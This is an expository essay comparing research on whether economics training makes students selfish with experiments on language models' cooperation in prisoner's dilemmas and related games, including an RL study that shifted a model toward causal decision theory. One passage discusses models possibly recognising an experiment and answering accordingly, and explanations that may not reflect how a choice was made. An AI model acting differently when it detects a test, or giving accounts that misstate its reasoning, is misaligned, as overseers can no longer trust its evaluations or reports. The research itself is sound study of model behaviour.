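Ifcher and Zarghamee's experiment is good evidence that such a lesson can change what people do next, but much weaker evidence that the change lasts. The heading presented the lesson as an explanation of "how to play games such as those you just played", so students may have taken it as instructions. Ifcher and Zarghamee put everything on screen to reduce any pressure to please the experimenter, but they point out that students in a real classroom may also do what they think the teacher wants.

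The 72 students who had already studied game theory defected 71% of the time before the lesson, compared with 56% for the rest, and gave $3.72 instead of $5.59 in the dictator game. Yet the lesson affected students who had previously studied game theory or economics at least as much as it affected the others. If a course had already permanently taught them to play selfishly, a lesson of a few paragraphs should have affected them less. The result fits a temporary cue better, although only a later session could have confirmed that the effect wears off.

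### Lost letters and student donations

Yezer and colleagues thought that games and surveys might measure how candid students are rather than how they behave. They left 64 unsealed, stamped envelopes in classrooms at George Washington University, 32 shortly before advanced economics classes and 32 shortly before other classes. Each contained ten $1 bills and a note saying the money was repayment of a loan. Finders returned 18 of the envelopes left before economics classes (56%) and 10 of those left before other classes (31%).

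This is the opposite of what we would expect from the games, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and a student from the next class may have picked up some of the letters. The experiment also can't separate the effects of selection from those of teaching. Still, a finder who posted a letter had no partner whose behavior they needed to predict and didn't know that researchers would be counting, so posting it is better evidence of care than cooperating in a laboratory game.

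In the survey, students put their own chance of returning a lost $100 at about 68%, whatever they were studying. In practice, the economics classes came closer to that figure. Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) notes that a course might make people more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing their behaviour.

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) used far more data, covering 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students at the University of Zurich. Every semester, each student there chooses whether to give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. Part of the gap existed before the students had attended any lectures, when 68.0% of new economics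 and business students gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students.

Frey and Meier tested whether studying economics makes students give less by comparing the same students across semesters. Among the 7,129 who had changed their decision about giving at least once, each extra semester of economics was associated with a drop of only about 2% in the odds of giving, which could easily be due to chance. Economics and business students in the later part of their degrees did give less often than beginners, but many students fail the exams that separate the two stages, so this gap may reflect who remains rather than what they were taught.

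The original gap came almost entirely from business students. In the first two years, when future business students and future economists took the same courses, 61% of the future business students gave, compared with 73% of the future economists and 71% of students in other subjects. Frey and Meier argue that any harm from economic theory should have been greatest among the future economists, who went on to study it most intensively, but they found no sign of harm in that group.

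Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found a more complicated pattern in donation records from the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less than others from the beginning, and further study made no difference. But students from other fields who took economics courses became less likely to give. Perhaps the majors' giving had less room to fall. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest instead that students who opt into economics courses may be more susceptible to what they learn there. If so, the courses did change those students, but might not change students required to take them.

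### Students before and after a course

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, surveyed the same students at the beginning and end of a semester at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The economics students came from four intermediate microeconomics courses, and the comparison group came from a nutrition course. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 completed both surveys. The surveys included games played for real money and paid students for correctly guessing what other players would do.

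The method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the economics group. If economics students gave 50 cents less at the end of the semester and nutrition students gave 40 cents less, the estimated effect of economics would be a drop of 10 cents. Any initial difference between the groups cancels out, as does anything that affected both equally during the semester.

Girardi and colleagues found that taking an economics course had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on their beliefs about other people's self-interest, whatever the course's content. Economics students were slightly less generous than other students at the start, and the two groups then changed in similar ways. In a later summary, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi (2024) suggests that one college course may not influence students deeply enough, or that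 students understand that economics isn't purely about selfishness, because markets also depend on honesty and cooperation.

This is a much better test of teaching than a comparison between fields, but a sample of 207 could miss a small effect. Students also usually take an introductory course before an intermediate one. If the first course had made them less generous, the difference would already have appeared in the first survey and looked like selection.

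A natural experiment in China avoids that problem. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) reports that Chen, Lin and Wang (2021) used college admissions cutoffs, which put students with nearly the same scores into different subjects. Economics students behaved no differently from others in trust, dictator and ultimatum games.

In a study of 218 business and social work students in Berlin, Petersen and colleagues reached a different conclusion. First-term business students gave away about 11 percentage points less of their money in a dictator game than first-term social work students, after adjusting for age and gender. Among final-term students, the gap was 18 points. It widened most when participants had to share money that a stingy stranger had passed on to them, from 3 points among first-term students to 15 among final-term students. First-term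 and final-term social work students behaved similarly.

Since the recipients had no choices to make, beliefs about their behaviour can't explain the results. But the final-term students were different people from the beginners, and less selfish students may have dropped out of the business degree. In Zurich, a similar decline between the early and late stages of a degree disappeared once Frey and Meier followed the same students over time.

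### Preferences and beliefs

In *Economics Students*, Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021) asked about preferences and beliefs separately. They surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada, 204 of them in economics, business and related subjects. To measure compassion, they had students rate how much they agreed with a statement that they worried about other people having less money than they did, not about how much they had themselves. Answers had predicted giving in dictator games in two other large samples.

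First-year economics students were less likely than other first-year students to score high on compassion (*p* = 0.037). The gap was not significantly larger among students in later years, which suggests that it comes from who chooses economics rather than from studying it. Espín and colleagues also measured the belief that people are selfish, by asking whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people willing to work. First-year students in all subjects gave similar answers, but in later years economics students were much more likely than others to agree, and the change in the gap was significant (*p* = 0.040).

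Espín and colleagues conclude that economics attracts people with different preferences and then changes their beliefs. The claim about beliefs is less secure. They acknowledge that the statement about benefits is a textbook claim, also taught at Granada, so advanced students may just have been repeating labour economics. A student can accept that statement and still expect Ben to leave the rice. The study also compared first-years with different students in later years. Girardi and colleagues followed the same students, paid them for accurate guesses about how others would play, and found no such change in beliefs.

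### Whether students come to care less

Etzioni concludes in his review that economists are less moral because of both selection and teaching. The evidence for an effect of teaching includes the honesty surveys, the Washington donations, and a study by Marco Faravelli in which advanced economics students favoured equal divisions less than beginners did. Faravelli's study, like the Berlin one, compares different people at different stages, and Yezer and colleagues could not reproduce the change in the honesty surveys. The Washington records are better evidence because they follow individuals, but they show a decline only among students who weren't majoring in economics. Etzioni wrote before the experiments in California and China and the before-and-after study in Massachusetts. With those included, the evidence for selection is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting effect of teaching.

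None of these studies shows that learning economics makes students care less about other people. The fall in dictator-game gifts in California comes closest, but it came within minutes of a lesson on how to play. If students came to care less over the course of a degree, the values they report should change too, and the evidence suggests they don't. The gap in compassion at Granada didn't widen significantly. In Berlin, final-term business students gave away less money than beginners but did not differ significantly on a standard measure of universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of all people. These measures rely on self-reports, however, and modest samples could miss a small decline.

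Frank, Gilovich and Regan also found that economics majors no longer defected more than other students when players could talk to their partners first and promise to cooperate. Etzioni notes that a later study found the same. A promise doesn't change the payoffs in a single round, and Hobbes's Foole would break it. The economics majors had probably heard more arguments for breaking it than the other students had, but they cooperated about as often.

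## How reasoning and abstract descriptions change language models' choices

A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers can give it the same dilemma again and change only the description, or only whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They can't test the same economics student on a dilemma both with and without the course behind her. Many participants in the laboratory experiments who were told to decide quickly also broke the time limit, whereas a model with no room to write out its reasoning can't break the rule against doing so.

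These experiments test acts. The explanations that models write offer some further evidence about how they reached their choices.

### The same dilemma with and without its story

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a public catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios. Each has the structure of one of six two-player games, and 490 are prisoner's dilemmas. In one of these dilemmas, the defence minister of a mid-sized state can accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or push ahead with the weapons, while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister does best by pushing ahead alone and worst by accepting limits alone, but both states do better if both accept limits than if neither does. The models being tested acted as advisers and recommended a choice.

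Fifteen models each advised both sides. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time and both defected 32% of the time. The remaining 21% were split decisions or answers that named no clear action.

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories and gave 14 of the models only the payoffs, with the choices labelled "Action A" and "Action B". Both sides defected 91% of the time and both cooperated about 3% of the time. The table shows results for some of the models.

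| Model | Both cooperate, story | Both cooperate, payoffs only | Both defect, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The models had differed enormously when they read the stories, but most of them gave the same answer when they saw only the payoffs. Removing the stories didn't make them more aggressive in general, though. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Going straight isn't a dominant choice, because it leads to a crash if the other driver does the same. Without the stories, the models reached the best joint result in Chicken slightly more often. Claude Opus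 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether in the prisoner's dilemma, but it cooperated more in the stag hunt, going from 70% to 90%. The formal argument for defection doesn't rule out cooperation in the stag hunt, because each side does best by cooperating if the other will.

The stories, however, also involve people other than the two players. In another scenario, two companies can each automate their clients' jobs as fast as possible or phase automation in with protections for workers. If both go fast, huge numbers of people lose their jobs, but the payoff table covers only the two companies. An adviser who cares about the workers has less reason to recommend caution when the description leaves them out.

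If Ana's *K* is 0.4 in the campers' game, she values giving Ben the firewood at −0.2, so she keeps it. If a third camper would also get a dollar's worth of warmth from Ben's fire, giving is worth 0.2 to her, so she gives Ben the wood. With the same *K*, she would therefore give it after hearing the whole story but keep it after seeing a two-player table. Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 98% to 0% could have the same explanation.

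A third version of the experiment avoids this problem by keeping the stories and all the people in them, and adding the numerical payoffs. Across the prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, the 14 models tested on this version reached an equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often than with the plain stories, and the best joint result 10.6 points less often. These changes are much smaller than those from removing the story, but they are better evidence that abstract description itself reduces cooperation.

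The effect also varied widely between models. The best joint result became 15 to 30 points less common for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller models. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and became more common for Grok 4.1 Fast. So for some models, adding the numbers is enough to change the recommendation even when the description still includes the people affected, while for others the recommendation changes only when the numbers are all that is left.

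Cobben and colleagues also examined 12,255 written explanations from four models across all six games. Explanations that led to the best joint result were 21 percentage points more likely than the rest to appeal to total welfare, 13 points more likely to appeal to fairness or the worst-off party, and 10 points more likely to mention AI safety. They were 27 points less likely to rest mainly on the player's own payoff. Two human experts who read 60 of the explanations found differences in the same directions.

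Recognising the formal argument did not by itself lead to defection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to dominant strategies or equilibria more often than the other three models, yet it recommended cooperation to both sides in three-quarters of the prisoner's dilemmas. Other considerations evidently often outweighed the formal argument in its recommendations.

### More reasoning before the answer

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) adapted the public goods game from Rand and colleagues' 2012 study, with GPT-4o in place of people. Each of the four players has 100 points and must contribute all of them or none. The players are not told to maximise their own points.

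In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Its contribution rate dropped sharply when they required five or six written steps of reasoning, and with fifteen steps it contributed only 33% of the time. In people, encouraging intuition over deliberation raises cooperation by about two percentage points on average, and may not raise it at all.

In a second test, GPT-4o gave an answer and was then asked to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and respond again. Contributions fell by 58%. This result is harder to interpret, because the request may have led GPT-4o to change its answer by implying that the first one was wrong. Its initial cooperation rate was also so close to 100% that almost any change would have lowered it. A useful control would be to make the same request in a game where the model initially defects.

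Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models. Each pair had one reasoning model, which writes out extended reasoning before it answers, and one non-reasoning model. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up 100 points so that the other gets 200, which is the campers' game with every payoff multiplied by 100. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points to divide.

| Without extended reasoning → with it | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to the public good | Points given in the dictator game |
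|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41 → 32 |

The very large drops in the first two rows may not be due to reasoning alone, because those rows compare different models. The last row compares one model with extended thinking off and on, and the change is small. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning.

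DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where each point it gave up would have been worth two to its partner, yet it gave away 28 points in the dictator game, where each was worth only one. No fixed *K* fits both choices, because a player with a *K* high enough to give in the dictator game (at least 1) would also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The model may have followed a norm of fairness, since the partner starts with nothing in the dictator game but with 100 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the reason, a drop in cooperation from 96% to 3% doesn't mean that a model has become indifferent to other players' results.

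Li and Shirado's other three games measured whether models would give up points to punish unfairness. Reasoning had no consistent effect. When one player took points from another, o1 gave up points to punish the taker 59% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 did so slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

When four copies of a model played the public goods game for ten rounds, GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points and o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too.

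Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found similar differences over 15 rounds. In each round, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. They then chose how much to contribute to their group's common fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Four models without extended reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. One reasoning model, o1-mini, contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

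Reasoning can't have helped o1-mini much. It earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 each copy would have received if none had contributed or paid to punish others. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous contributor, earned 46.8.

But Llama's cooperation may have come partly from a mistake. In one explanation, it recommended giving all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, though, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token contributed. Some people in laboratory experiments make a similar error, contributing because they think it will earn them more. Llama also gave a sensible selfish reason to contribute, which was that a large contribution might attract rewards.

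Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and got a result that doesn't fit the study's title: the model's average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 to 12.6. The last figure is uncertain because budget limits restricted them to one run at the highest level, and contributions fluctuated during it. But if reasoning generally eroded cooperation, contributions should have fallen as effort increased.

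In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in four one-shot dilemmas. Their prisoner's dilemma adds 1 to each of the campers' payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model nearly always defected, and Gemini 3 Flash did so even with its reasoning switched off. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

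Unlike Li and Shirado, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. This is equivalent to telling it to act as though *K* were 0, and a player who follows that instruction should defect in a single-round game. The result shows that the newer models can follow the instruction whether or not they write out their reasoning, but not what they would have done without that instruction. GPT-4o was the exception in cooperating, though it wasn't clearly being kind. In some cases it recognised that one action was dominant but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

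The best evidence about reasoning itself comes from comparisons that keep the model the same.

| Model and game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-shot public goods (Li and Shirado) | 96% contribute | 33% contribute |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prisoner's dilemma (Li and Shirado) | 100% cooperate | 96% cooperate |
| o3-mini, repeated public goods (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 9.3 tokens of 20 | 12.6 tokens of 20 |
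| Gemini 3 Flash, prisoner's dilemma (Tewolde and colleagues) | Almost always defects | Almost always defects |

GPT-4o was the only model that extra reasoning made much less cooperative. The much bigger differences in cooperation between reasoning models and other models probably owe a good deal to how developers trained them.

### When self-interest favours cooperation

A player who defects because the payoffs favour it should cooperate when the payoffs favour cooperating. Suppose the campsite office paid each camper 2 for leaving something on the shelf. Ana would then gain 1 by giving, whatever Ben did, and Ben would still gain 2 from her giving. Game theorists call this a harmony game, because each player's best choice is also best for both.

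de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested six models in a harmony game and in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The partner was a computer script with a stated reputation and a face that reacted to each result. Three older models without extended reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time in the harmony game. Three newer reasoning models always cooperated.

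The older models sometimes made obvious mistakes. GPT-4o defected in one harmony game even though cooperating would have earned it more whatever its partner did. Defecting again seemed "safer" because the partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. A model that makes this mistake may also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because it misreads the payoffs. A better reasoner would then seem less kind only because it understood the game.

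The newer models also cooperated about as often as the older ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but with a generous partner they cooperated 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the older models. Their choices depended more on how the partner played, and the partner's facial expressions no longer had a significant overall effect.

De Melo and colleagues warn that the newer and older models differ in training data, size and safety training, as well as in whether they reason at length. When the researchers reduced how much the newer models could think, those models still did better in the harmony game than the older ones. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from training and not from the reasoning a model writes before a choice.

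Models can also find a self-interested reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they believe that the other player will reason as they do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* describes an experiment with nine models, again instructed to maximise their own points. With no information about the other player, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0% to 100%.

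Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the change somewhere between 60% and 80%. If a model treats the percentage as the chance that the other player will copy its choice, and assumes that the other player will otherwise defect, the percentage equals the correlation *C*. Evidential decision theory (EDT) then recommends cooperating above 50%.

The models also responded to the size of the benefit. When the researchers increased it enough to lower EDT's threshold to 20%, and then to roughly 10%, three of the models almost always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

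Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Even at 100%, it reasoned that defection was dominant and that both players would therefore defect, which is the causal decision theorist's reply to Hofstadter. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but stopped cooperating as similarity approached 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

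The explanations showed little concern for the other player. Nearly all referred to the model's own payoff, and few appealed to the players' combined welfare. When the similarity was high, up to 96% used something like Hofstadter's superrational argument. A model that defects against a stranger and cooperates with a near-copy is therefore much like a selfish Ana who leaves firewood for a camper who thinks as she does.

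### What mediators and contracts restore

The campers could also agree to change the game. They might sign a contract under which anyone who keeps while the other gives must pay the other 1.5. A lone keeper then ends up with 0.5 instead of 2, and a lone giver with 0.5 instead of −1, so each does better by giving, whatever the other does. Or they could let the site manager decide for them. If both hand over the decision, the manager leaves both the wood and the rice on the shelf. If only one does, the manager keeps that camper's goods safe. Neither camper can then do better by refusing.

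Tewolde and colleagues let models propose arrangements like these and vote on which to use. They also tested repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose past choices were visible. The table shows the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over the four dilemmas. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

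| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved | After more successful models take over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Visible past choices | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition removed what little cooperation there was without an arrangement, but strengthened cooperation when an arrangement rewarded it. The models mostly explained their cooperation in terms of their own payoffs and equilibrium play, as Mira would. Contracts and mediators can therefore restore cooperative behavior among players who don't care about one another, but somebody has to enforce the payments or carry out the mediator's plan.

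When the researchers based the similarity signals on how often two models actually agreed about moral questions, the models achieved about 73% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, about as much as with a mediator. They achieved almost none of it when the signals came from a difficult knowledge test, on which the models gave very different answers.

Cobben and colleagues also tested mediators and contracts, but only by adding a few sentences to their scenarios. A recommendation from a respected mediator raised the share of best joint results from 62% to 93%. The recommendation did not change the payoffs or what the other side would do, so the improvement mostly measures how readily the models follow trusted advice.

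A contract that bound only the other side to cooperate raised the share by 3 points. This is not surprising, because Ana still gains 1 by keeping her wood when Ben has to leave his rice. In Chicken, such contracts raised crashes from 6% of games to 38%, because models on both sides often went straight when told that the other driver was committed to swerving.

### Choosing or reciting

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a language model that sees the familiar payoffs might answer "defect" from memory without working anything out. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game's familiarity helps explain why their models handled it better than the other three games. They also suggest that even models without extended reasoning may have trained on reasoning that other models wrote. If so, such a model could have learned the conclusion of the dominance argument as a habit, and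 switching off its reasoning wouldn't remove that habit.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, almost certainly wasn't following the argument for defection. It went from cooperating on both sides in 77% of the stories to defecting every time when given only the payoffs, as a perfect strategic player would. But in a game where one action is best for both players and neither has any reason to choose the other, its rate of choosing the best action also fell from 100% to 0%. It probably picked the same label every time.

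Recitation can't fully explain the stronger models' choices. A model that was only repeating a memorised answer to the prisoner's dilemma wouldn't cooperate more readily when the benefit increases fivefold, or cooperate every time in the harmony game. In the similarity experiment, several models calculated the 50% threshold explicitly.

But misleading cues can still sway a model that is able to calculate. The researchers told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. When the instructions described the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Haiku defected at every level. These models seem to combine calculation with learned associations. Their explanations may not show which determined a choice,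 since De Melo and colleagues caution that a model may justify a choice without describing how it was made.

A model might also recognise an experiment and give the answer it associates with one. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the explanations for signs of this and found them in only 0.34% of cases. But a bare payoff table is much harder to mistake for a real decision, and it may be a cue to treat the question as an exercise. The California students who read a lesson on how to play such games may have responded to a similar cue.

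Models could be reciting their cooperative answers too. In many of the stories, the cooperative choice has a responsible-sounding name such as "limit" or "delay", and the alternative is "accelerate" or "rush". A model that had learned to favour caution about AI would recommend cooperation in these stories without comparing anyone's payoffs. Researchers could test this with stories in which the reckless-sounding choice is the one that helps the other side. If a model switched to that choice, its cooperation in the original stories would be better evidence that it was responding to how the choices affected people.

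## Whether language models' defection persists and spreads to other situations

A model that defects when it is given a payoff table may still be helpful in its next conversation, which starts afresh. Training, however, changes the model itself and can affect every later conversation. If training in a few dilemmas changes what a model does or believes in other situations, that is some evidence that its defection is a disposition.

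### Training a model against its own copy

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 dilemmas. In each, the other player was a copy of Kimi reading the same instructions. In one dilemma, two vendors at a fair can each hold the standard price or slash it, with the same payoffs as the campers. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The instructions never used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

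The researchers trained Kimi with reinforcement learning. At each step, Kimi answered every dilemma 16 times. A program calculated what each answer would earn on average against the other 15, then subtracted the average score of the whole group. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

The table shows the scores with the campers' payoffs.

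| Cooperators among the 16 answers | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 14 | 0.73 | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, a defector scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 answers cooperate or all 16 defect, each scores the group average and training changes nothing. The method therefore never rewards a cooperative group for doing better than an uncooperative one. Once a few answers defect, defection spreads, and the average score falls from 1 towards 0.

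One commenter thought that a falling score meant the training had gone badly wrong. The reply was that the trained model would still beat the original against any fixed opponent. Training improves each answer as though the other answers would stay the same, which is also how Ana would reason about her copy under causal decision theory (CDT). *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a related result, that one family of learning methods can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT in such environments.

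With either of two changes to the setup, reinforcement learning would teach cooperation instead. If the program gave each player the pair's combined payoff, two cooperators would each get 2, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0. A comment on Redwood Research's blog suggests fixing the random element in the model's answers so that both copies always make the same choice. Cooperating would then earn 1 and defecting 0. Training taught defection here because Kimi's answers varied independently and the program scored each one separately.

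### What changed in Kimi

At the start of training, Kimi worked through the dominance argument in the vendors' dilemma but decided to hold its price, because its copy would do the same and both would earn 1 instead of 0. After 70 steps, it still noticed that the other vendor was a copy, but concluded that "both will recognize this dominance" and slashed the price.

The researchers then asked the models directly which decision theory is correct. Across 1,000 samples, the trained model named causal decision theory (CDT) 3.4 times as often as the original. The researchers also tested the models on 130 benchmark questions that show whether a model favors CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT). After training, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the original model answered yes in none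 of 20 samples and the trained model answered yes in 18.

Most of the benchmark answers that changed were about situations somewhat like those in the training. Of the 24 that moved to CDT, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were dilemmas against copies, 3 were stag hunts and only 3 were abstract. The two that moved away from CDT were also abstract. Kimi's answer to the question about which theory is correct is therefore better evidence than the benchmark that the change reached its general opinions.

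Those opinions also depended on the wording. LessWrong is a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating with a copy. When asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, the trained model reasoned its way to agreeing with the forum and answered no in all 20 samples. One commenter argued that a model has no single preference among decision theories and mostly gives the answer it predicts the user wants. That could explain this inconsistency, but not why the same question got such different answers before and after training.

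The researchers say the experiment shows only that the effect is possible. They tested one model in a very simple setting designed to produce the effect cheaply. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on such obvious dilemmas. The pressure towards CDT might be much weaker in more varied training with several models, although there might also be far more of that training. Developers might also easily override the effect with other training. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

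The experiment shows a change in Kimi's choices and in the theory it endorses, but the researchers didn't measure kindness. A camper can accept CDT and still give Ben her firewood if her kindness weight *K* is above 1/2. Kimi's original cooperation wasn't clearly kind either. In the vendors' dilemma, it held its price because that would earn it a point. Training may have removed this selfish reason to cooperate without affecting any concern for others. A commenter asked whether the trained model's ethics had also deteriorated, but nobody has tested that.

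### Ten rounds with a known end

A game with several rounds can reveal more about a disposition than a single choice. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, as stated in the instructions. The options had neutral labels such as J and F. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic skill.

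The last round separates players who cooperate for future benefits from those who have some other reason.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9, then stopped completely in the last round. Its written explanations often mentioned trust and reputation in the earlier rounds, but shifted to strategy and defection in that final round.

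Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they cited fairness and mutual benefit in their explanations even at the end. But he can't rule out that they weren't inclined to use backward induction. They may also have been copying their partner's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Its partners were computer scripts, some of which always defected, so part of the fall from 100% to 57% probably reflects the scripts' behaviour.

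Claude Opus 4.5 also recommended defection every time when Cobben and colleagues gave it only the payoffs of a one-shot dilemma. The last round of Affonso's game gives a selfish player the same reason to defect, but the model cooperated in that round more than half the time. So nine rounds with the same partner, or some other difference between the instructions, was enough to stop it from always defecting when given abstract payoffs.

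Cooperation has moved in opposite directions at two developers.

| OpenAI's Mini models | Cooperation | Google's Flash models | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

The two columns didn't both fall, as they should have if better reasoning steadily eroded cooperation. Turning on extended reasoning also made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both modes. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models, though a comparison of finished models can't show which part of the training matters. The decline at OpenAI didn't occur in all its newer models, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the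 time.

The individual figures may be unreliable for two reasons. The nine most advanced models played each scripted partner only once per game. They also never played other models, whereas the other 16 did, so part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano may be due to their partners. The trends in the table are more reliable because all six of those models played under the same conditions.

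Some models' disposition to cooperate or defect appears to extend to related games. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, was also the least trusting when it had to send money to a partner who might not return any. But how often a model cooperated was a poor predictor of how much it demanded in bargaining.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found that a reminder could change such behaviour in small models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue short-term gains and abandon cooperation. After a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all the rounds, several began to cooperate with partners who cooperated. They could recognise the value of reciprocity but hadn't been planning far enough ahead. A reminder about payoffs would have the same effect on Mira, so the result doesn't show whether the models care about their partners.

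### Longer memories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer memory often reduces cooperation between language models, even though it lets players reward kindness and punish cheating more accurately. They had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The researchers instructed the models to aim for long-term rewards and varied how many past rounds each model could see, from none to 80.

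In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

If a model can remember 80 rounds, a single defection and every retaliation that follows each stay in its memory for that long. Players with a two-round memory soon forget the defection and can start again. If Ana and Ben kept a complete log of who had left what, one bag of rice forgotten in June could still be spoiling their exchanges in August.

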